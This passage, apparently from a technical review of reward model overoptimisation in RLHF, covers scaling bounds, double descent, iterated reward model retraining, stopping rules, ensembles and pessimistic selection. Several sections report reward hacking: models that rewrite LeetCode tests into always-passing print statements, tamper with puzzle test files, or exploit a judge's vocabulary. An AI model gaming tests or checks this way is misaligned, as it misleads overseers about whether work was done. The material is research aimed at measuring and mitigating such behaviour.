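Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no method can raise the average gold reward above the reference level by more than

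σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is constant, this grows as √min(log M, K). The proof handles pressure and data separately. A policy within K nats of the reference can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), which is the gain from a perfect proxy in the linear example. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Since rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. A developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the highest of N such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

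The researchers construct a favourable dataset to show that the bound is nearly attainable. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking, and the policy picks from the top of that ranking. For large M and K, this comes within a factor of √2 of the bound.

The independence assumption is strong, because a reward model's usefulness depends on generalising to answers it has not seen. In the linear example, 200 samples and a budget of 50 nats give an average true value of 8.9, while the bound for 200 comparisons, with σ = 1 and p = 1, is about 3.5. The linear example can exceed the bound because all possible answers share the same 100 weights, so the data provide information about every answer. The independence assumption rules this out.

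The experiment does not fit the formula neatly either. The largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, so with p = 1 the formula would level off at around 1,500 comparisons, but the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000. The formula allows this only if p is at most about 0.5%, and the fits do not estimate p. The square-root-log law is therefore better supported as a description of these measurements than as a consequence of the theory.

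Neither the bound nor the fits rule out a dip. The bound limits the best possible use of the data, but a particular way of fitting a reward model can still do worse with more data. The fitted curve always rises with M, so it would smooth over a small dip. Each of the ten datasets behind a fit is also roughly twice the size of the one before, so they could miss a dip between two sizes. In the linear example, measuring only at 60, 120 and 240 samples would give cosines of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.92 and miss the dip.

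Choosing the best n separately for each M can also hide a dip. Suppose extra data made a proxy easier to exploit at n = 1,000 but not at n = 50. True value at n = 1,000 would fall, but the peak over all n might not. The dip in the linear example would still appear, because the best choice there is always the largest budget allowed. Gao and colleagues' measurements at n = 1,000 are better evidence about fixed optimisation pressure, and they also show steady improvement above 2,000 comparisons.

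In both experiments, a gold model supplies the labels, so neither includes raters who reward the wrong things. If the weights behind human ratings were at an angle of 30 degrees to w, the cosine in the linear example would level off at 0.87 no matter how many ratings people gave.

### Repeated passes over the same comparisons

Training for longer on the same comparisons helps much less than collecting more. Gao and colleagues compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. The validation losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The extra data raised the gold score substantially, while the extra passes did not change it.

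In other settings, repeated passes do harm. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, reports that its reward models memorised their training data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass. The developers therefore trained them on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons for one pass, then on about 350,000 better ones at a lower learning rate.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the damage to items that appear in very few comparisons. In their example, answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. Under the usual model of noisy preferences, C wins its comparison with probability 0.27. If C wins, a fit that runs to completion scores it far above A, because no other comparison offsets that result. A policy that maximises the score then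 picks C, even though its true reward is 0.

Early in training, a single comparison among a thousand has had little influence, which helps explain why stopping after one pass works. Training longer does not lead to a second descent here, because each further pass only widens the gap between C and A.

In the example, expected true value dips and then recovers as more data is collected. If nobody has compared C with anything, a fit that starts from zero leaves C between A and B, and the policy correctly picks A. One comparison between A and C lowers expected true value from 1 to 0.73. Three comparisons raise it to 0.82, five to 0.88, and a large number to nearly 1. This kind of dip could occur in a dataset of any size, as long as new and rarely compared kinds of answer keep entering it.

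Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that works like regularisation. After each pass through the data, they move the labels partway towards the reward model's predictions. Pairs with many comparisons still end up with the right scores, while a single surprising result loses its influence before the model can fit it fully. In their experiments, this produced better reward models than the standard loss, both in small artificial problems and with neural networks.

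### Why a dip is hard to find in reward models

No published measurement seems to show a language-model reward model whose true value rises, falls and rises again as comparisons are added. The usual training recipe makes that pattern unlikely. A reward model that sees each comparison once generally does not come close to fitting them all, so wrong labels have less opportunity to distort it. Aouad and colleagues trained for a single pass with a small amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that early stopping and the randomness of gradient descent also act as regularisers.

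Pretraining probably also affects where the threshold falls. A reward model usually starts as a language model that already represents many features of text, so it only has to learn from the comparisons how to weigh them. If 5 features accounted for all the differences in true value and the model already isolated them, the threshold in the linear example would be at 5 samples, far below the size of any dataset in use. If the model had to learn millions of separate weights, every real dataset would be far below the threshold, and more data would help there too. A dip is visible only if the threshold lies within the range of dataset sizes measured.

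Label noise makes a dip more likely. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) predicts double descent in the number of samples for a two-layer nonlinear network trained on noisy labels. The derivation relies on some unproved simplifications, which simulations support. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, so the steady improvement they found is weak evidence about human data. Aouad and colleagues ran a better test with noisy labels, and the rising trend held there too.

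Nobody fully understands why large networks often improve steadily with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2020, noting that it happens even without careful regularisation. These experiments don't cover a developer who trains a reward model from scratch, runs many passes over a few thousand noisy comparisons and uses no penalty. That developer has more reason to check for a dip.

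### Value estimates in reinforcement learning

Double descent does appear in a neighbouring problem. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. In *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023) studied how well a model with N adjustable weights learns these values from m distinct visited states. They measured error as the gap between the estimate for each state and the sum of the reward received and the estimate for the next state.

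The error peaks where the number of weights, N, equals the number of distinct states in the data, m. One experiment used Taxi, a small simulated environment, with 5,000 recorded moves covering 310 distinct states, and the error peaked at about 310 weights. The peak appeared in the error over all states but not in the error on the recorded moves, so a developer who looked only at the training data would miss it. It shrank with stronger regularisation and as the data covered more of the states.

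The threshold here depends on the number of distinct states, so recording the same moves again does not shift it. Gao and colleagues similarly found that new comparisons helped and repeated ones did not. But Brellmann and colleagues estimate the values of states under fixed behaviour and do not optimise against those estimates. Their result shows that a learned value function can have a double-descent error curve, but not that an agent's true reward would follow the same curve.

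Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a broader claim on weaker evidence. They trained networks of five sizes on Frozen-Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a small icy grid, and tracked the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how random they are. In one of the larger networks, entropy fell, rose at around 3,500 episodes and then fell again. They treat a sustained fall in entropy as a sign of the second descent, and liken this network's extra rise and fall to triple descent, in which error peaks twice. But an agent with low entropy can still have settled on a bad route. They leave tests of generalisation to later work, so the experiment does not yet show that the agents' performance rises, falls and recovers.

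## Second rises that come from a new proxy or a stronger policy

True value can rise, fall and rise again over training even if every fixed proxy gives a curve that falls permanently. Suppose a developer trains a policy against one reward model until true value drops, then switches to a better reward model. The combined curve shows a second rise, although neither reward model produced one alone. A second rise may also occur when the policy learns to solve tasks it previously could not, so that solving them earns more reward than exploiting the proxy.

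### Retraining the reward model

A reward model usually learns from answers written by the reference policy, so its training data includes few of the answers that later exploit its errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to overrate apologies, so the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed. Iterated RLHF corrects such errors by collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of this process on a language model with 410 million parameters.

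1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In the first round, this is the reference policy.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers build a training set from the newest comparisons alone, from all rounds together, or from a sample of all rounds that keeps the size constant.
4. They train a new proxy, with 70 or 160 million parameters, from the same initial checkpoint (saved set of weights) each time. Some variants combine it with the proxies from earlier rounds.
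5. They choose a policy to start from: the reference policy again, the policy from the previous round, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights.
6. They run 6,000 steps of PPO against the new proxy, with a weak KL penalty.

The new comparisons help because more of them pair an exploit with an ordinary answer. If a share p of answers uses an exploit, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about two in 1,000 pairs at p = 0.1% and 500 in 1,000 at p = 50%. At p = 100% there are none, because every pair compares one exploit with another. Retraining should therefore work best before the policy has collapsed onto a single exploit, or with pairs that mix old and new answers.

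In the first round, the average gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept a positive score at those distances. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though the training set was no larger than in the first round, so the gain did not come only from having more data. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

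Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), suggests one reason for shrinking gains. Suppose that k rounds share a total distance d equally, that the distances add up, and that α and β never change. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which gives a total of

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, the final gold score is 1.8 with one round, 3.0 with two, 3.8 with three and 4.3 with four. None of these runs dips, because no round goes past its own peak. In this model, a dip before retraining means only that the earlier round went on too long.

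### Repairing the proxy without repairing the policy

Restarting from the reference policy was the most robust choice, but it makes a recovery look better than it is, because discarding the damaged policy restores some of the lost value by itself.

When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's damaged policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy's answers too uniform for further training to improve them. A better proxy can therefore fail to help a policy that has already stopped exploring. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but could not fix the worst runs.

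Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did produce a recovery without restarting. They also collected no new labels. Instead, they refitted the reward model to the old comparisons, giving each pair the weight

(current probability of answer A × current probability of answer B) / (the same product under the reference policy)

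Refitting the proxy gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, true reward rose and then fell, but training reached a better policy after the proxy was refitted. Two refits brought the policy close to the best possible, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

They then tried the method on language models. The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

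| Task and model | No refit | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The second refit added less than the first in all six rows, and in one it made the result slightly worse. Only the first row averages several runs. The pattern did not hold with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, where the win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and then to 70.4%.

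It is less clear that the new reward model caused the improvement. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run test, changing the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. They also flattened the weights heavily for stability, raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from letting the policy move further from the original.

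A developer can also update the reward model at every step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on school and competition maths. A strict rule-based checker picks out a correct answer from the policy, another language model rewrites it to be wrong, and the reward model is trained to score the correct version higher. With a frozen reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 58% to below 52% near step 120, as the training reward approached its maximum. With the updated reward model, accuracy ended at about 58% without collapsing along the way, which is a better outcome than a collapse followed by a second rise.

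### When a stronger policy does worse

True value can also rise again under a fixed proxy if the policy gets better at the task. Suppose that passing a test earns a reward of 1, whether the policy solves the task or exploits the test. If an attempt to solve succeeds with probability s and an attempt to exploit succeeds with probability h, training favours solving when s is larger than h. A policy whose s grows from 0.1 to 0.8 could abandon an exploit that works half the time, and true value would recover. If the exploit always works, solving can at best earn the same expected reward.

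The reference policy's value profile may show no sign of such a recovery, because it covers only answers that the policy already produces. But greater ability can raise h as well as s.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They used progressively larger networks, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. True reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it dropped abruptly at the network size where the agent switched to a different strategy.

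In one environment, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short average journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed it slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck but kept average speed high because the more numerous cars on the motorway kept moving fast. In the same environment, letting the agent adjust its acceleration in smaller steps also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

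The Atari game Riverraid went the other way. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some agents instead found a bug that kept the plane still at the start.)

Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed where the gold score peaked. Perhaps their larger language model had no new strategy comparable to parking on the slip road. Pan and colleagues report no case in which a still larger network restored true reward after a drop.

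### Exploitation that recedes and returns

Recent runs on coding tasks show that a temporary improvement can be misleading. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the code that tested their solutions. In the first 10 steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new checks. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and this exploit became their dominant behaviour. Each model showed this pattern in all five runs.

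After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without that access. A developer who stopped monitoring at step 20 would have missed this.

A policy keeps solving problems legitimately only if doing so earns reward often enough. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately, while Llama, which solved fewer, returned to exploitation. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and lower limits shortened the legitimate phase in both models. This supports the comparison of s with h, but the early exploits had earned little reward, so the experiment does not show a policy abandoning an exploit that already earns a lot of reward.

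*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles whose true reward could be calculated exactly. The models could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that defined and tested it. Of eight models, two learned to tamper, and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and followed this with reinforcement learning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, then tampered in over 96% of its answers, though Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did.

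Subtracting a penalty whenever Qwen2.5-7B tampered made its true reward recover. This changes the proxy, because an exploit now scores lower than a solution. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked even better. Tampering stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles.

### Telling a real recovery from a false one

Researchers can find the cause of a recovery by splitting the run at the bottom of the dip. One copy of the policy continues with the old reward model and another with the new one, with all other settings, including the KL penalty, unchanged. The new proxy is responsible if only the second copy recovers, and was not needed if both do. To see whether ability has grown, researchers can block the exploit, as Wu and Tang did by removing access to the tests, and evaluate the policy from before and after the recovery.

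Exploitation can fall without true value rising. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction not to modify the tests, tampering fell below 20%, but true reward dropped to zero. The exploitation rate also depends on which answers are counted. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers pass a test and 40 of those are exploits. If 400 answers later pass and 40 are still exploits, the rate among passing answers falls from 40% to 10%, while the rate among all answers stays at 4%. Reporting the numbers of solutions, exploits and ordinary failures avoids this ambiguity.

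A policy that exploits the gold scorer raises the gold score while other measures of quality stay flat, and its answers may drift towards a style the scorer rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

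Iterated training makes this problem harder to see. If the gold model labels every round, each new proxy can learn its mistakes, and the gap between proxy and gold scores shrinks whether or not the answers improve. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots. The remedy is a blind comparison between answers from the bottom of the dip and later ones, made by a judge that supplied none of the training labels, ideally people. With 400 comparisons, a 55% preference for the later answers is about two standard errors above an even split.

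**Too few samples in the tail.** An upturn at the far end of the plot can appear because few runs or answers remain there. Suppose eight runs reach 150 nats, six with a gold score of −0.5 and two with 0.5. If only the two better runs continue to 200 nats, the average rises from −0.25 to 0.5 even though no run has improved. Plotting each run separately shows whether this has happened, and new runs show whether the upturn repeats.

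A test can miss rare failures in the same way. If 99% of answers are worth 1 and the rest are worth −100, average true value is slightly below zero, but a test on 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no failure and reporting an average of 1. Testing many more answers from the same policy would show whether the high average is real. Checking the whole distribution of scores also helps. Wolf and colleagues found that the proxy and gold distributions diverged again at high KL in every round, a mismatch that the average scores did not fully capture.

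**Different test prompts.** True value jumps when the test set changes, or drifts upwards as a training schedule moves to easier tasks. After learning to exploit the LeetCode tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems but 57.3% of HumanEval, an easier set. Switching from LeetCode to HumanEval would look like a large recovery. The effect disappears when saved copies of the policy from before, during and after the dip are all scored on the same held-out prompts.

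Even a real recovery may not last. *SimHack* (2026) found that the initial rate of exploitation did not determine when exploitation took over, and that the learning rate, the choice and order of training prompts, and the number of answers sampled all affected the timing. A longer run can test whether a recovery lasts. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), easier training problems had reduced exploitation by step 400. Training continued to step 800 in case slower learning had only delayed exploitation, but the rates hardly changed.

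## How to choose how hard to optimise

A developer can set the optimisation pressure in four steps.

1. Estimate the value profile. Score many outputs with the proxy, then get true labels for a sample from each band of the ranking, with extra labels at the top.
2. Compute the whole best-of-n curve from the profile.
3. Choose n, a temperature or a KL budget, and test the choice on prompts that played no part in it.
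4. Measure again whenever the proxy or the policy changes.

### Where to spend the labels

Labelling outputs at random wastes most of the effort. Of 500 random outputs, about 450 fall below the 90th percentile of the proxy score, and there is only a 5% chance that any come from the top 0.01%. It is better to split the ranking into bands, each about a tenth as wide as the one below, and label a similar number of outputs in each. The highest-scoring of n outputs comes from the band between quantiles a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so the developer can work out which labels matter at each n.

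| Band of the proxy ranking | Share of outputs | Share of winners, n = 17 | Share of winners, n = 460 | Share of winners, n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 90th percentile | 90% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 90th to 99th | 9% | 68% | 1% | 0% |
| 99th to 99.9th | 0.9% | 14% | 62% | 0% |
| 99.9th to 99.99th | 0.09% | 1.5% | 32% | 0.2% |
| Above the 99.99th | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 99.8% |

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 outputs for each of 100 prompts, ranks them within each prompt, and labels one output per band per prompt. That takes 500 labels. If true value is 0 or 1, the average for each band has a standard error of at most 0.05. The curve is a weighted average of the bands, so its standard error is at most that of the least certain band. Any leftover labels should go to the upper bands, where the profile is most likely to turn.

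This calculation treats true value as constant within a band, but as n grows, the winners move towards the band's upper edge before they leave it. If the labels suggest that true value changes within a band, the developer should split that band and label more outputs.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the top share δ of the ranked outputs is unlabelled and nothing is known about its true value, the estimated average true value at n can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true value. With δ = 0.01%, this limit is 1% of the range at n = 100, about 10% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000. They therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of outputs per prompt.

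### From the profile to a choice

Multiplying each band's average by bⁿ − aⁿ and adding up the results gives the curve at any n, with no further labels. If the five averages are 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 1, the result is the example discussed earlier:

f(n) = 1 + 0.99ⁿ − 0.5·0.9ⁿ − 0.9999ⁿ

The same labels can help a developer choose a KL budget. The developer can reweight the labelled outputs by e^(λ × score), as the ideal policy under a KL penalty does, and estimate how average true value changes with λ. They must also weight each label in proportion to the share of outputs its band represents. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so this estimate is a starting point, and the developer still needs to label outputs from saved copies of the actual policy during training.

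The highest point on an estimated curve is probably an overestimate, because chance errors help determine which point is highest. Gui and colleagues therefore use half of the prompts to decide whether and where to cap n, and the other half to measure the gain from the cap.

They tested the procedure on 65 pairings of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. They capped n, the number of answers drawn, at the best value found in the first half of the data if the top four answers there were worse than average. In the other half, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all pairings, compared with always using 32 answers. Nearly all of this gain came from six code generation pairings, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. For some of these, accuracy fell from the first extra draw, so the best choice was not to optimise at all.

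The average value of the top answers predicted well which pairings needed a cap. It ranked a pairing that benefited from a cap above one that did not about 98% of the time. An ordinary measure, how often the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, did so about 97% of the time, and the difference was too small to show which measure is better. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, did worse than chance.

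### Rules for stopping

Researchers have proposed several other ways to decide when to stop. They differ mainly in how much the developer must know about true value.

| Rule | What it needs | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues | Proxy scores and true scores for one set of outputs | Where the estimated slope of true value is zero |
| Mixture rule, by Yano and colleagues | Proxy scores only | Where the best incorrect answer should overtake the best correct one |
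| Angle rule, by Karwowski and colleagues | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true value | Where the proxy gains too little per unit of distance |
| Data-based budget, by Aouad and colleagues | The number of comparisons, M, and one earlier measurement | At a KL that grows with log M |

HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which true value stops rising. It also works for soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ acts as an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When the highest scores are unreliable, a developer can keep n fixed and lower λ.

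Khalaf and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of small open language models. In an artificial test, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set true value equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring responses, where true value fell as the score rose. When the top 5% were corrupted this way, a tuned λ gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. They also tested trained proxies against a separate gold model. Soft best-of-n reached the peak true value and avoided the fall in cases where overoptimisation occurred, but the best λ was zero when the proxy was misleading throughout.

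The weakness is the assumption of a single turning point, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip. In the example curve, the first peak is at about n = 17 and the trough is at about n = 460. Newton's method, one of the standard techniques that Khalaf and colleagues suggest, converges to the trough if it starts at n = 300. Bisection needs a range where the slope has opposite signs at the two ends, so it fails between 1 and 1,000, where both slopes are positive. Between 50 and 1,000, it finds the trough.

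Stopping at the first downturn avoids the trough but may miss a higher peak further along. The safe approach is to compute f(n) across the whole labelled range, at points evenly spaced in log n, and choose the n where it is highest. This needs no more labels than HedgeTune does.

### Stopping without labels

The mixture rule works on one problem at a time. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger standard deviation, the rule calculates the number of draws, n, at which the best incorrect answer should score as high as the best correct one, and stops sampling after that point. It never stops before 32 draws, because the approximation is poor for small samples.

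Yano and colleagues found that the rule used 21% to 32% fewer answers than a fixed budget of 8,192 draws, depending on the reward model, and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The benefit was larger on problems where best-of-n had gone wrong. With the smallest reward model, the rule raised accuracy on those problems from 3.7% to 7.9%. But 32 draws would have given 15.8%, so the rule recovered only about a third of the loss.

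The rule can also miss a recovery. In the 1.4% of cases where accuracy should fall and then recover, incorrect answers score higher on average, so the rule confuses them with correct ones. Allowing the rule to stop only when the two groups' mean scores differ by at least 1 cuts that share to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of all cases eligible for a useful stop from 71% to 57%. A two-part fit would also probably miss a group of excellent answers that makes up one output in 10,000.

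### Stopping from a bound on the proxy's error

The angle rule comes from the polytope picture of reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer knows only that the direction of true value lies within θ degrees of the proxy's. Then a step within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction cannot lower true value. Such a step raises the proxy by at least sin θ per unit of distance, if a step straight along the proxy's direction raises it by 1. The rule stops optimisation at the first step that raises the proxy by less than sin θ per unit of distance.

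In the earlier two-dimensional example, the proxy is height and the angle θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold, sin θ, is 0.71. Moving left along the shallow ceiling gains 0.45 of height per unit of distance, so a developer following the rule stops there, just before true value would fall. Moving along the steep ceiling gains 0.89, so the developer continues and true value keeps rising. A more cautious developer who assumed 70 degrees would have a threshold of 0.94 and would stop at the steep ceiling too, missing an improvement in true value.

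Karwowski and colleagues found that the rule prevented every fall in their simulated environments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost less when the angle was small. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the guarantee no longer holds, and true value can fall as far as it would without the rule. The rule also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of resources to estimate for a large system. It suits settings where losing some reward is acceptable but a fall in true value is not.

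Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their upper bound allows at most about 2.3 extra nats for ten times as many comparisons, which for best-of-n means multiplying n by about ten. They also construct a dataset to show that the bound is nearly attainable, but it supports only half as many extra nats, which means roughly tripling n. A developer whose best n was 50 with 20,000 comparisons might therefore try values of n between roughly 160 and 500 after collecting 200,000.

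The formula cannot set the first budget because it depends on the share of answers relevant to any one prompt, which nobody has measured. The experiments also did not test the budget rule directly, because their fits were for the peak true value.

### When to measure again

A value profile describes one proxy applied to one policy's outputs, so changing either can make the profile out of date. In the Tulu experiment by Gui and colleagues, just leaving the question out of the proxy's input moved the estimated best n on MATH-500 from 64 to 4. New types of prompt are also a reason to measure the profile again.

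Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, so a profile measured at the start describes the outputs less accurately as training continues. A KL penalty does not remove the need for new labels, since in Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted only like early stopping. A sensible schedule is to label outputs at fixed KL intervals, and sooner if the proxy score jumps. The judge that supplies these labels should not be used in training, as with any check on a recovery.

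### Ensembles

A developer can try to move the peak, rather than stop at it, by making the proxy harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

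Suppose five models score an exploit 9, 8, 9, 2 and 8, and a good answer 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6. The exploit ranks higher by mean score, 7.2 to 6.2. The good answer ranks higher by lowest score, 6 to 2, and also by the mean minus half the variance, 6.1 to 3.7. Both cautious methods work here because one model gave the exploit a low score.

The experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies that mostly had 44 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. Neither cautious method led to overoptimisation under best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's mean score did lead to overoptimisation when labels were wrong. At the largest n, ensembles scored about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

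Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it on their own. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

Later work is less encouraging. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) summarises earlier findings that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. How much an ensemble helps depends largely on whether its models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their actual error, partly because all of them had been fine-tuned from the same language model. If all five models in the example had scored the exploit at 8 or above, no way of combining their scores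 would have helped.

Coste and colleagues also started every ensemble member from the same pretrained model. Their ensembles probably succeeded partly because a gold model supplied the labels and the proxies' errors came mainly from noise and limited training. Using different seeds can average out such errors, but it cannot correct a preference for confident prose if all the human raters share it.

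It is also unclear how much to discount a reward for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that reward models should output a probability distribution over rewards, so that developers can derive the discount from it instead of choosing it by trial and error. Getting the distribution right for unfamiliar answers remains a problem.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues changed the selection method but kept the same proxy. In best-of-n, raising n produces better candidate answers but also makes the selection rely more on the highest proxy scores. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, controls these effects separately. N sets the number of answers drawn, and β limits how far the selection can move from the reference policy.

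An answer gets a weight of zero if its score is below a cutoff, and above the cutoff its weight rises with the score at a constant slope of 1/β. The method sets the cutoff so that the average weight is 1, then accepts each answer in a fresh batch with a probability proportional to its weight. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to the intended distribution but does not make that distribution more extreme.

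In the example profile, if each answer's score is its percentile and β is 0.005, the cutoff is the 90th percentile, and no answer becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. About 81% of selected answers come from the good band between the 90th and 99th percentiles, so average true value is 0.81, compared with 0.76 at the first peak of best-of-n. The pessimistic method needs about 90 draws to have a 99% chance of finding an acceptable answer, and further draws do no harm.

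A bad choice of β can still ruin the result. At β = 0.00005, the cutoff rises to the 99th percentile, nearly every selected answer is an exploit, and average true value drops to 0.02. Labels from each band are therefore just as useful for choosing β as for choosing n.

Huang and colleagues compare worst-case guarantees for the two methods. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers. Let C measure how much more often a good policy gives its own typical answers than the reference policy does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards on a fixed scale, the possible shortfall from the good policy is

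best-of-n: C/N + ε√N

pessimistic selection: ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The first term in the best-of-n formula shrinks as N grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because there are more chances to select an error. The formula for pessimistic selection does not depend on N, provided N is large enough for the sampling to work. With the best settings, the bound for best-of-n shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), and the bound for pessimistic selection shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting the error ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore tightens the best-of-n bound by a factor of 100 and the pessimistic selection bound by a factor of 1,000.

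On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-n eventually lost accuracy as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy stayed almost level. The method's guarantee is only a lower bound, so if it does better than guaranteed at a small N, it can still lose that advantage at a larger N. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, and the researchers found that tuning β was important.

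Best-of-n looks better when judged by win rate, meaning how often its answer beats an alternative. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that it is optimal by this measure if n is well tuned. Performance can still fall when n is too large, and the paper offers a regularised version that avoids this. Developers who can measure how performance changes with n may therefore only need to choose n well.

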